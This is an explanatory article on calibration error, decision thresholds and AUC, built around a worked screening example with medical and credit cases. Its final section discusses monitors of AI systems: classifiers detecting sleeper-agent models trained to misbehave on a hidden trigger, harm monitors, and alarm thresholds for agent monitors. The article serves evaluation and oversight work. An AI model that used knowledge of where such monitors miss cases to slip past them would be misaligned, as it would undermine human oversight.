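# Adaptive calibration error: judging predicted probabilities in high-stakes classification

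## Predicted probabilities, calibration and ranking

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) measures the gap between a classifier's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. A classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes, for example by labelling a tumour malignant or benign, or by predicting whether a loan applicant will repay. Many classifiers also output a probability, which people act on in medicine, lending and safety monitoring. To compute ACE, an evaluator sorts the predictions by probability, divides them into bins with equal numbers of cases, and averages the bins' gaps between predicted and observed rates. The better-known expected calibration error (ECE) uses bins of equal width instead.

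The underlying ideas are older than machine learning. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration errors, traces them to the forecasting literature of the 1970s and 1980s, and weather forecasters were comparing their percentage forecasts with actual rainfall as early as 1920.

### From a score to a label

A binary classifier predicts whether an outcome happens. Typically the model first computes an unbounded number for each case, called the logit. In logistic regression the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs; in a neural network it is the output of the last layer. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the logit z to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of −3 becomes about 0.05, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each logit and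 divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that outputs between 0 and 1 should be called probabilities only if they have a probabilistic interpretation, and a sigmoid does not provide one. Checking whether a score of 0.05 corresponds to 5 events in 100 cases requires observed outcomes.

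A cut-off turns the score into a label. Cases at or above the cut-off receive one label and the rest receive the other. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.3 counts as negative at a cut-off of 0.5 but positive at a cut-off of 0.1. A cut-off that determines what somebody does next is called a decision threshold.

### Calibration and ranking

Predicted probabilities are calibrated if a fifth of the cases that receive 0.2 have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. Write X for what the model knows about a case, f(X) for the predicted probability, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Calibration then means

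E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average of Y among all cases that share a prediction, and since Y is either 0 or 1, that average is the frequency of the event. In their survey *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) write the same condition as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s for every score s.

The calibration condition groups cases by their prediction and ignores everything else about them. A group with a predicted risk of 0.2 may include patients whose own risk is 0.1 and others whose risk is 0.3. For the same reason, two calibrated models can give different chances of rain tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) see no contradiction here because the models average over different sets of days.

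Ranking, which much of the literature calls discrimination, is a separate property. It describes how well the scores place cases with the outcome above cases without it. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

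Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration, or vice versa. Suppose there are four patients, two sick and two healthy, each representing a large group of patients just like them. If a model gives the sick patients 0.02 and the healthy ones 0.01, its ranking is perfect because every sick patient scores above every healthy one, but its calibration is very poor because everyone who receives 0.02 is sick. If a model instead gives all four patients 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated because half of them are sick, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. Gopalan and Hu note that any model that always predicts the average outcome has this defect.

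Models in clinical use can also rank patients about equally well but differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would select 206. Judged by AUC alone, NICE Framingham looks marginally better, even though it would select nearly twice as many men. Evaluators can easily miss such problems because many don't check calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning prediction models in medicine omit calibration more often than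 any other performance measure.

### The true calibration error

Hardly any real model satisfies the calibration condition exactly, so the useful question is how badly it fails. The true calibration error is

E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

The calibration error is the average, over the whole population, of the absolute gap between each prediction and the frequency of the event among cases given that prediction. For the timid model above, the gap is 0.98 for half the patients and 0.01 for the other half, so the error is 0.495. For the constant model the error is 0.

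Nobody can compute this quantity directly from a dataset, because the inner term, E[Y | f(X)], is a frequency in the whole population and each case shows only a 0 or a 1. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, use the example of a meteorologist who announces a 0.7 chance of rain. One day's weather cannot prove that forecast right or wrong; one can only check whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days with that forecast. For most classifiers, even this check is not directly possible, because their scores vary continuously and hardly any two cases share exactly the same score. Evaluators therefore pool cases with similar scores into bins, and their estimate depends partly on where they draw the edges.

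The term "expected calibration error" (ECE) has two meanings. Gopalan and Hu, like many theorists, use it for the population quantity just defined, while applied papers mostly use it for a binned estimate of that quantity. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) did much to popularise the applied usage. It first states the population quantity without naming it, then introduces ECE as an approximation with equally spaced bins. A theorem about ECE may therefore not apply to the ECE in a table of results. In what follows, "true calibration error" means the population quantity, "ECE" means the estimate with equal-width bins, and "ACE" means the estimate with equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of cases.

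### The reliability diagram

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, or calibration plot. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins and plots one point per bin, with the average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

Silva Filho and colleagues build their reliability diagram from 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, so that point sits above the diagonal. Most of the other points do too, because the forecasts tended to be slightly too low. They also warn against the common error of plotting each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the average prediction in that bin. This can make a perfectly calibrated model appear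 to miss the diagonal by up to half a bin's width.

Points above the diagonal mean that the event happens more often than predicted, and points below it mean that it happens less often. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared solar-flare forecasts and found that the curves for two forecasting centres ran below the diagonal, a sign of overprediction. In a validation on 894 women, the ADNEX model underpredicted malignancy. Its curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

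Overconfidence looks different from overprediction, though readers often confuse the two. An overconfident binary model gives probabilities that are too near 0 for low-risk cases and too near 1 for high-risk ones. Its points therefore lie above the diagonal on the left of the diagram and below it on the right. For example, cases predicted at 0.05 might have the event 12% of the time, and cases predicted at 0.9 might have it 75% of the time. A modeller can change the predictions but not the observed frequencies, so correcting overconfidence means moving these points horizontally towards the middle.

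Diagrams for image classifiers usually plot the share of correct predictions against the probability of the predicted class alone, called its "confidence", so overconfidence instead appears as points below the diagonal. In the best-known example, Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. An old five-layer network called LeNet had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an average confidence far above its accuracy. They explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training lowers the loss by raising the network's confidence.

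That result is now dated, and it does not hold for neural networks in general. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work from 2021 which found that two newer kinds of image model, MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

A reliability diagram alone also doesn't show how many cases each point represents. A large gap may be based on three patients or three thousand, so many evaluators add a histogram of the predictions.

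### More than two classes

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean several things. Full multiclass calibration requires that among cases given probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three diseases, the diseases occur in those proportions. Gupta and Ramdas consider this infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, so most work uses a weaker definition. Classwise calibration checks the probabilities for each class separately. Confidence calibration considers only the most likely class and requires that predictions made with confidence 0.6 be right 60% of the time, whatever the class. Top-label calibration, in Gupta and Ramdas's sense, requires this separately for each predicted class. In their example, a model predicts one disease for one group of patients and a different disease for another group of the same size, both with probability 0.6. In the first group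 20% have the predicted disease, and in the second everyone does. Confidence calibration is perfect because the average is 60%, but every patient's predicted probability is 0.4 away from the actual rate in their group. Some papers use "top-label calibration" to mean confidence calibration. *h-calibration* (2025) lists both ECE and ACE as measures of top-label calibration, but either works just as well on a binary outcome.

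### Recalibration

If a trained model ranks well but its probabilities are miscalibrated, an analyst can often fix them without retraining the model by fitting a correction to held-out data. Four methods for doing this recur in the literature.

- Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the held-out cases and replaces each logit z with the probability σ(az + b).
- Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single fitted number T, which softens the probabilities when T is above 1 and leaves the predicted class unchanged.
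- Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the observed frequency there.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and learns both the edges and the heights of the steps from the data.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for a binary outcome, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to 0. Even so, it cut the ECE of the overconfident ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3% in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Recalibration does not always fix the probabilities, however. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* describes a model with excellent ranking whose highest predicted risks remained too extreme even after isotonic regression. The study attributes this to the training procedure, which weighted the classes unequally.

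### The screening example

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients for a disease and assigns each patient one of three scores. An event is a patient who turns out to have the disease.

| Group | Patients | Predicted probability | Events predicted | Events observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 15 | 0.03 |
| B | 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 8 | 0.02 |
| C | 100 | 0.55 | 55 | 55 | 0.55 |
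| All | 1,000 | 0.08 (average) | 80 | 78 | 0.078 |

The totals in the bottom row nearly match, with 80 events predicted and 78 observed, because the errors in two groups nearly cancel. Group A has ten more events than predicted and group B has twelve fewer, so anyone who compared only the totals would miss both errors. On a reliability diagram, A would sit above the diagonal, B below it and C exactly on it.

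The model also ranks the two groups in the wrong order, since patients in B score higher than patients in A but have the disease less often. This limits what recalibration can do. Temperature scaling keeps B above A at any T, so it cannot match both observed rates. Isotonic regression, whose fitted probabilities cannot decrease as the score rises, would merge the two groups and assign all 900 patients a probability of 23/900, or about 0.026. Histogram binning with one bin per group would reproduce the observed rates and reverse the order of A and B.

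For now, we treat the observed rates as the true ones. This is a strong assumption, since eight events among 400 patients are weak evidence for a rate of 0.02, and we will drop it once the calculation includes sampling noise.

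## Setting the decision threshold, and why class labels are not enough

A doctor who learns that a patient has a 5% risk of disease still has to decide whether to intervene. That decision depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes, which we write as c_FP and c_FN. A false positive is an intervention for someone who didn't need it, and a false negative is a missed event. We assume for now that correct decisions have zero cost.

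If the patient has the disease with probability p, intervening is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Intervening is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN. Solving for p gives the rule: act when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the unit can be money, days of illness or anything else. In Gopalan and Hu's example, someone loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1.

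In the screening example, suppose a missed event is 39 times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 39) = 0.025. Based on the model's probabilities, the clinic would intervene in groups B (0.05) and C (0.55) but not in group A (0.01).

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that the best decision compares the threshold with the true frequency among cases that share a score. Nobody knows that frequency, so decision-makers use the score instead. This makes no difference if the model is calibrated, but in the screening example it causes two mistakes. The observed rate in group A is 0.03, which is above the threshold, yet the clinic would leave those 500 people untreated. It would also treat the 400 people in group B, even though their observed rate of 0.02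 is below the threshold.

### Where the costs come from

Correct decisions usually have costs too. A patient whose cancer is found early may still die, and treatment itself does harm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, allow for this by replacing c_FP with the extra harm of an unneeded intervention and c_FN with the benefit of a needed one. They apply this to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. Their estimates are 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a treated cancer, 5 for unneeded surgery and 0 for a healthy patient left alone. The benefit of a needed intervention is 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of an unneeded one is 5 − 0 = 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

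Such figures are often unavailable. Clinicians can more easily say how many false alarms they would accept for each event found. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/17, again about 6%, and an answer of 39 gives the 0.025 of the screening example. Clinicians can disagree widely. Van Calster and colleagues note that a 10% threshold is often recommended for ADNEX, but they heard a range from 5% to 40% in discussions with clinicians from different countries.

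Costs must also be measured from a common baseline. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticises a widely used German credit dataset whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The mistake doesn't affect the threshold here, because the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds 1/6 whether it counts the forgone profit as a cost of refusing or as a gain from lending. But Elkan shows that the table gives wrong totals when it is used to compare different sets of customers.

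The analyst should not search the data for the cut-off with the best statistics. In one set of ADNEX data, Wynants and colleagues found that a cut-off of 31% minimised the number of misclassified patients, but raising the cut-off from 6% to 31% would increase the share of cancers missed from 2% to 12%. The optimum could also differ in another sample.

### What labels report in the screening example

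Many evaluations ignore how serious each kind of error is, set the threshold at 0.5 and report accuracy, the share of correct labels. Another popular summary is the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The table gives accuracy and F1 for five ways of treating the 1,000 patients.

| Groups treated | Events found | Events missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
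|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78 | 0 | 0.922 | 0 |
| C (cut-off 0.5) | 55 | 23 | 45 | 0.932 | 0.618 |
| B and C (cut-off 0.025) | 63 | 15 | 437 | 0.548 | 0.218 |
| A and C (best, given the observed rates) | 70 | 8 | 530 | 0.462 | 0.206 |
| All | 78 | 0 | 922 | 0.078 | 0.145 |

Cutting at 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.932, compared with 0.922 for treating no one. The cut-off finds 55 of the 78 events but raises 45 false alarms. Accuracy reflects only the net result, ten fewer errors among 1,000 patients, and hides the 23 missed events. Treating A and C is the best policy at the stated costs, yet it has half the accuracy of the 0.5 cut-off and a third of its F1.

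### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy counts a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. When the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5 for every problem. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives prostate cancer screening as a case where this makes no sense, since a missed cancer may kill and a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Computing accuracy at a better threshold doesn't help. At a threshold of 0.025, the clinic treats a missed event as 39 times worse than a false alarm, but accuracy still weights the two errors equally, which contradicts the clinic's choice of threshold.

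The problem is easier to see when the outcome is rare, because a model that never predicts it is then nearly always right. People often recommend F1 here, since it is 0 for such a model. But F1 leaves out the true negatives and depends on which outcome counts as positive. If "no disease" is the positive class, the same labels from the 0.5 cut-off have an F1 of 0.963 instead of 0.618.

F1 also implies a threshold, because treating one more group raises F1 only if that group's event rate is above half the current F1. If only group C is being treated, the next group's rate must be above 0.31, which is more than twelve times the threshold derived from the costs. This figure has nothing to do with the disease or the treatment, and it would be different for another model.

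Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate the consequences in a simulation where they know every patient's true risk. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each and set the decision threshold at 0.1. A model that gave the true risks had an average accuracy of 0.408. They then distorted the risks, dividing those below 0.5 by ten and pushing the rest towards 1, and accuracy rose to 0.737. The distortion moved everyone with a true risk below 0.5 under the 0.1 threshold, so the model was in effect using a threshold of 0.5 on the true risks, where accuracy is highest. A similar distortion around the average risk raised F1 from 0.500 to 0.563.

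The same thing happened with real patients. Recalibrating ADNEX, which had underestimated risk in its validation study, cut its calibration error from 0.091 to 0.017. But at the 10% threshold, accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.691 and F1 from 0.818 to 0.756, so anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the miscalibrated one. The corrected probabilities were higher and put more women above the threshold, which meant fewer missed cancers but many more false alarms.

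Accuracy is still the default metric. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy.

### The 2025 guidance for medical AI

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) assesses 32 performance measures for models that support medical decisions. The guidance applies two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. Second, it should have a clear focus, either describing only statistical performance or evaluating decisions in a way that properly accounts for the consequences of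 errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

| Verdict | Measures |
|---|---|
| Essential | AUC; calibration plot; a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit; plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome |
| Acceptable but not essential | ECE and other summaries of the calibration plot; overall scores such as the Brier score |
| Descriptive use only, in pairs | Sensitivity with specificity; positive with negative predictive value |
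| Inadvisable | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index, F1, Matthews correlation coefficient, kappa, diagnostic odds ratio; area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUC; two improper overall measures |

Net benefit weighs the events found against the false alarms at a given threshold. Accuracy meets the first criterion only at a threshold of 0.5, while balanced accuracy and the Youden index meet it only when the threshold equals the prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve fails the second criterion because it ignores true negatives without accounting for the consequences of errors.

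The guidance expresses reservations about calibration error as a single number because the number hides the nature and direction of the miscalibration, which the calibration plot shows. This also applies to ACE, since the calibration groups the guidance describes typically hold equal numbers of patients, as ACE's bins do.

A reporting guideline for orthopaedic research, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, nonetheless calls F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient "particularly important for imbalanced datasets". Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, keep F-scores among their core measures but also ask for calibration and decision-curve analysis. Van Calster and colleagues answer the argument from imbalance by saying that the rarity of a disease is a fact about the population, whereas the consequences of errors depend on the decision.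 That seems right, and neither F1 nor the Matthews coefficient takes those consequences into account. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims, though, about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives cannot be counted.

### Where a probability is worth more than a label

A label commits everyone who uses it to one threshold. This matters most when the consequences of errors differ between users. Flores and colleagues describe a dispute over when to recommend tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Different sources set the threshold at a predicted risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A woman who knows that her risk is 2.5% can apply any of these thresholds or her own, but she can't if she knows only that she is "high risk".

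Costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan considers a bank that decides whether to refuse a card payment. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

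Thresholds also change over time. Wynants and colleagues report that in 2013 American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease, and that a later guideline from another US body raised them again. A hospital that had stored probabilities could apply each new threshold immediately, but one that had stored only labels would have to run the model again.

When capacity is limited, how far down the list the clinic goes depends on the number of places. With 300 places, the screening clinic would take all of group C and half of group B. Class labels with a threshold of 0.025 would mark 500 patients as positive and give no way to choose among them. A ranking would be enough to make that choice, but not to decide whether every place is worth filling. With 600 places, the last 100 would go to patients in group A, whose predicted risk of 0.01 is too low to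 justify treatment.

Decisions often involve more than two options. Surgery calls for a higher threshold than a scan, so a clinic might do nothing below 0.025, order a scan between 0.025 and 0.3, and consider surgery above that. The same score can be compared with both thresholds.

Finally, we can combine probabilities with other evidence. A patient in group B has a predicted risk of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a second test gives a result that is a quarter as common among sick people as among healthy ones. The odds fall to 1 to 76, a probability of 0.013, and the patient drops below the threshold. (This assumes that the test result is unrelated to the model's score among the sick and, separately, among the healthy.) Elkan proves a similar formula for moving a model to a population where the disease is more or less common. The formula multiplies the odds of each prediction by the ratio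 of the new base-rate odds to the old. It requires the model's inputs to have the same distribution among sick people in both populations, and likewise among healthy people.

### When labels are enough

Suppose instead that a hospital has one protocol with a single threshold that correctly reflects its costs. It can then count the false alarms and missed events at that threshold, multiply each count by the cost of that error, and compare the total with that of any alternative, without knowing whether the probabilities are calibrated. If the screening model gave group C a score of 0.95 instead of 0.55, its calibration would be much worse, but no decision at 0.025 would change. Wynants and colleagues also accept that risk groups tied to fixed recommendations are more practical than a continuous risk in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate.

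A model may do better at the thresholds that will be used by giving up accuracy elsewhere on the scale. In the tamoxifen case, Flores and colleagues trained one version of a tree-based model specifically for a 2% threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, it was the worst of the four models compared, but between 1.66% and 3% it was the best. A doctor who will only use thresholds in that range should prefer it.

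Even here, the evaluator should report false alarms and missed events separately. Adding them together, as accuracy does, again treats them as equally harmful.

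## Checking the ranking with AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes a model at every threshold, whereas counts of false alarms and missed events describe it at only one. For each threshold, the evaluator computes the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of events that the model flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-events that it flags. The curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis.

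In the screening example, 78 patients have the disease and 922 don't. The model gives only three different scores, so its curve has four points.

| Groups flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 55/78 = 0.705 | 45/922 = 0.049 |
| B and C | 63/78 = 0.808 | 437/922 = 0.474 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines join the points because the patients within a group have no order. A perfect model's curve runs up the left edge and along the top, while scores unrelated to the outcome produce a curve along the diagonal.

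The AUC is the area under this curve, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It also equals the pairwise chance that we used to define it earlier, with ties counting half. Clinical papers such as *Tipping the Balance* (2026) also call it the concordance statistic, or c-statistic. If S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ the score of a random negative one,

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

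### Counting pairs in the screening example

There are 78 × 922 = 71,916 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The table sorts these pairs by the sick patient's group.

| Sick patients | Sick patient scores higher | Tied | Sick patient scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in A | 0 | 7,275 | 6,555 |
| 8 in B | 3,880 | 3,136 | 360 |
| 55 in C | 48,235 | 2,475 | 0 |
| All 78 | 52,115 | 12,886 | 6,915 |

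Each of the 12,886 ties counts as half a correctly ranked pair, which gives 6,443. Adding the 52,115 correctly ranked pairs gives 58,558, and dividing by all 71,916 pairs gives an AUC of 0.814. The area under the four-point curve is also 0.814.

### Why AUC ignores most miscalibration

Replacing every score s with φ(s), where φ is any strictly increasing function, does not change the AUC. For any two scores a and b, φ(a) > φ(b) exactly when a > b, and φ(a) = φ(b) exactly when a = b, so each pair keeps its value of 1, ½ or 0.

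Squaring preserves the order of numbers between 0 and 1, so if we square every probability in the screening example, the AUC is still 0.814. But the scores become 0.0001, 0.0025 and 0.3025. The model now predicts about 31 events instead of 80, although 78 occurred, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.025 would stop treating group B.

The same proof applies to useful corrections such as Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling of a binary model. Both are strictly increasing, so neither can change the AUC. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, point out two exceptions among common recalibration methods. Isotonic regression can give different scores the same value, which creates ties. With more than two classes, some software recalibrates each class separately and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a case's new score for one class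 also depends on its scores for the others.

### When miscalibration reverses the order

AUC does respond to miscalibration when it puts cases in the wrong order, as happens with groups A and B. Suppose we give each group its observed rate as its score, so that A (0.03) moves above B (0.02). The 15 sick patients in A now outrank the 392 healthy ones in B, which adds 5,880 pairs to the total. The 8 sick patients in B no longer outrank the 485 healthy ones in A, which removes 3,880. The total rises by 2,000 to 60,558, bringing the AUC to 0.842. No order of the three groups gives a higher AUC.

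Isotonic regression gets halfway there. It merges A and B, so all pairs between the two groups become ties, and the AUC is 0.828.

An evaluator who sees only the AUC of 0.814 can't tell that 0.842 was possible, but the ROC curve can show that the groups are in the wrong order. When the order is right, the curve gets flatter from left to right. Here its slope rises from 0.24 across group B to 0.37 across group A, which makes a dent. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, shows that a cut-off inside a dent never minimizes the expected loss, however the two types of error are weighted. In this example, that cut-off flags B and C, and for any weighting, either flagging C alone or flagging everyone gives a lower expected loss.

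### Why a high AUC can mislead when outcomes are rare

Both axes of the ROC curve are rates within a class, so the AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. That is convenient for comparing populations, but it hides the number of false alarms. Suppose the clinic screened 92,200 healthy people instead of 922, with the same 78 sick patients and the same share of healthy people in each group. The AUC would still be 0.814. But group C would now contain 55 sick patients and 4,500 healthy ones, so only about one in 83 of the people flagged would have the disease. (The predicted probability of 0.55 would also be far too high.)

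*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a challenge on detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, makes this point about endoscopy. It adds that the area under the precision-recall curve, often recommended for rare outcomes, doesn't by itself show the burden of false alarms either.

AUC is also the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and most of that range may be irrelevant. For example, an operator might monitor a million harmless interactions with an AI system each day and be able to review 1,000 false alarms, which is an FPR of 0.1%. One detector scores 99% of harmful interactions above every harmless one and the remaining 1% below them all. Another scores every harmful interaction just below the top 1% of harmless ones. Both have an AUC of 0.99, but at an FPR of 0.1%, the first detector catches 99% of the harmful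 interactions and the second catches none.

### Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

This problem arose in privacy research on membership inference attacks, which are used to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack that labels an example as training data when the model's loss on it is low. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time, with equal numbers of training and other examples. But it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training examples. Nearly all its accuracy above chance came from recognising examples that had not been in the training data.

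Conversely, an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of only 0.5005, yet it is a serious breach for the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, optionally, summarizing it with the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. False-positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width of an ordinary plot, but on a logarithmic axis the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

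A later proposal applies both recommendations to alignment classifiers, which detect deception and other misbehaviour by AI systems. It was a response to Anthropic's April 2024 work on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when they encounter a hidden trigger. Simple classifiers detected this misbehaviour from the models' internal activations with AUCs above 0.99. When several detectors all score about 0.99, the AUC hardly separates them, and a reader needs the other numbers to tell which one works at an FPR of 0.1%.

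Several 2026 papers report the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% alongside the AUC, and explains that this TPR can matter more when monitoring is costly. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors with a model's own refusals. It sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless requests as the model refuses, because any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall.

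Choosing the model with the highest AUC can mean choosing the worse alarm, because AUC can fall while performance at the alarm threshold improves. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that was optimised only for the part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% FPR it caught 81% of the targets instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence for the method itself, because the researchers had already looked at the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% FPR reduced the TPR from 72% to 57%.

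A single low FPR is only one point on the curve, and which classifier ranks first can depend on the point chosen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, with two detectors of unusual inputs. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance from familiar data.

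| Method | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

Each column has a different winner. Measuring low FPRs also requires a lot of data, because a single false alarm among 922 healthy patients is already an FPR of 0.11%.

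An evaluator who knows the costs should look at the part of the ROC curve that contains the best policy for those costs, which is not always at a low FPR. Carlini and colleagues dismiss the part of the curve above an FPR of 50% as useless, which is reasonable for an attacker who needs to be sure. But in the screening example, the best policy at the stated costs treats groups A and C, which gives an FPR of 57%.

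### Hand's objection and the reply

A well-known weakness of AUC is that when two models' ROC curves cross, the model with the larger area may be worse at every threshold anyone will use. Hand cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best throughout. His deeper objection is that comparing models by AUC amounts to assuming different misclassification costs for different models.

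Suppose we don't know the costs of the two errors. We could assign a weight to each possible ratio of costs, assume that the user picks the best cut-off for each ratio, and average the resulting losses. Hand proves that AUC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that come from the model's own scores. If π is the share of cases with the outcome, and we scale the two costs to add up to 2, the average loss is

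4π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

For a calibrated model, AUC implicitly weights the possible decision thresholds by the distribution of the model's predicted probabilities. After we give each group its observed rate, the screening model predicts 0.02 for 40% of patients, 0.03 for 50% and 0.55 for 10%, so its AUC uses these three numbers as thresholds, with those weights. At these thresholds, a missed event is 49, 32 or 0.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. A model that gave everyone 0.078 would put all the weight on a threshold of 0.078, where a missed event is about 12 times as harmful, even though the patients, the disease and the treatment are the same. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

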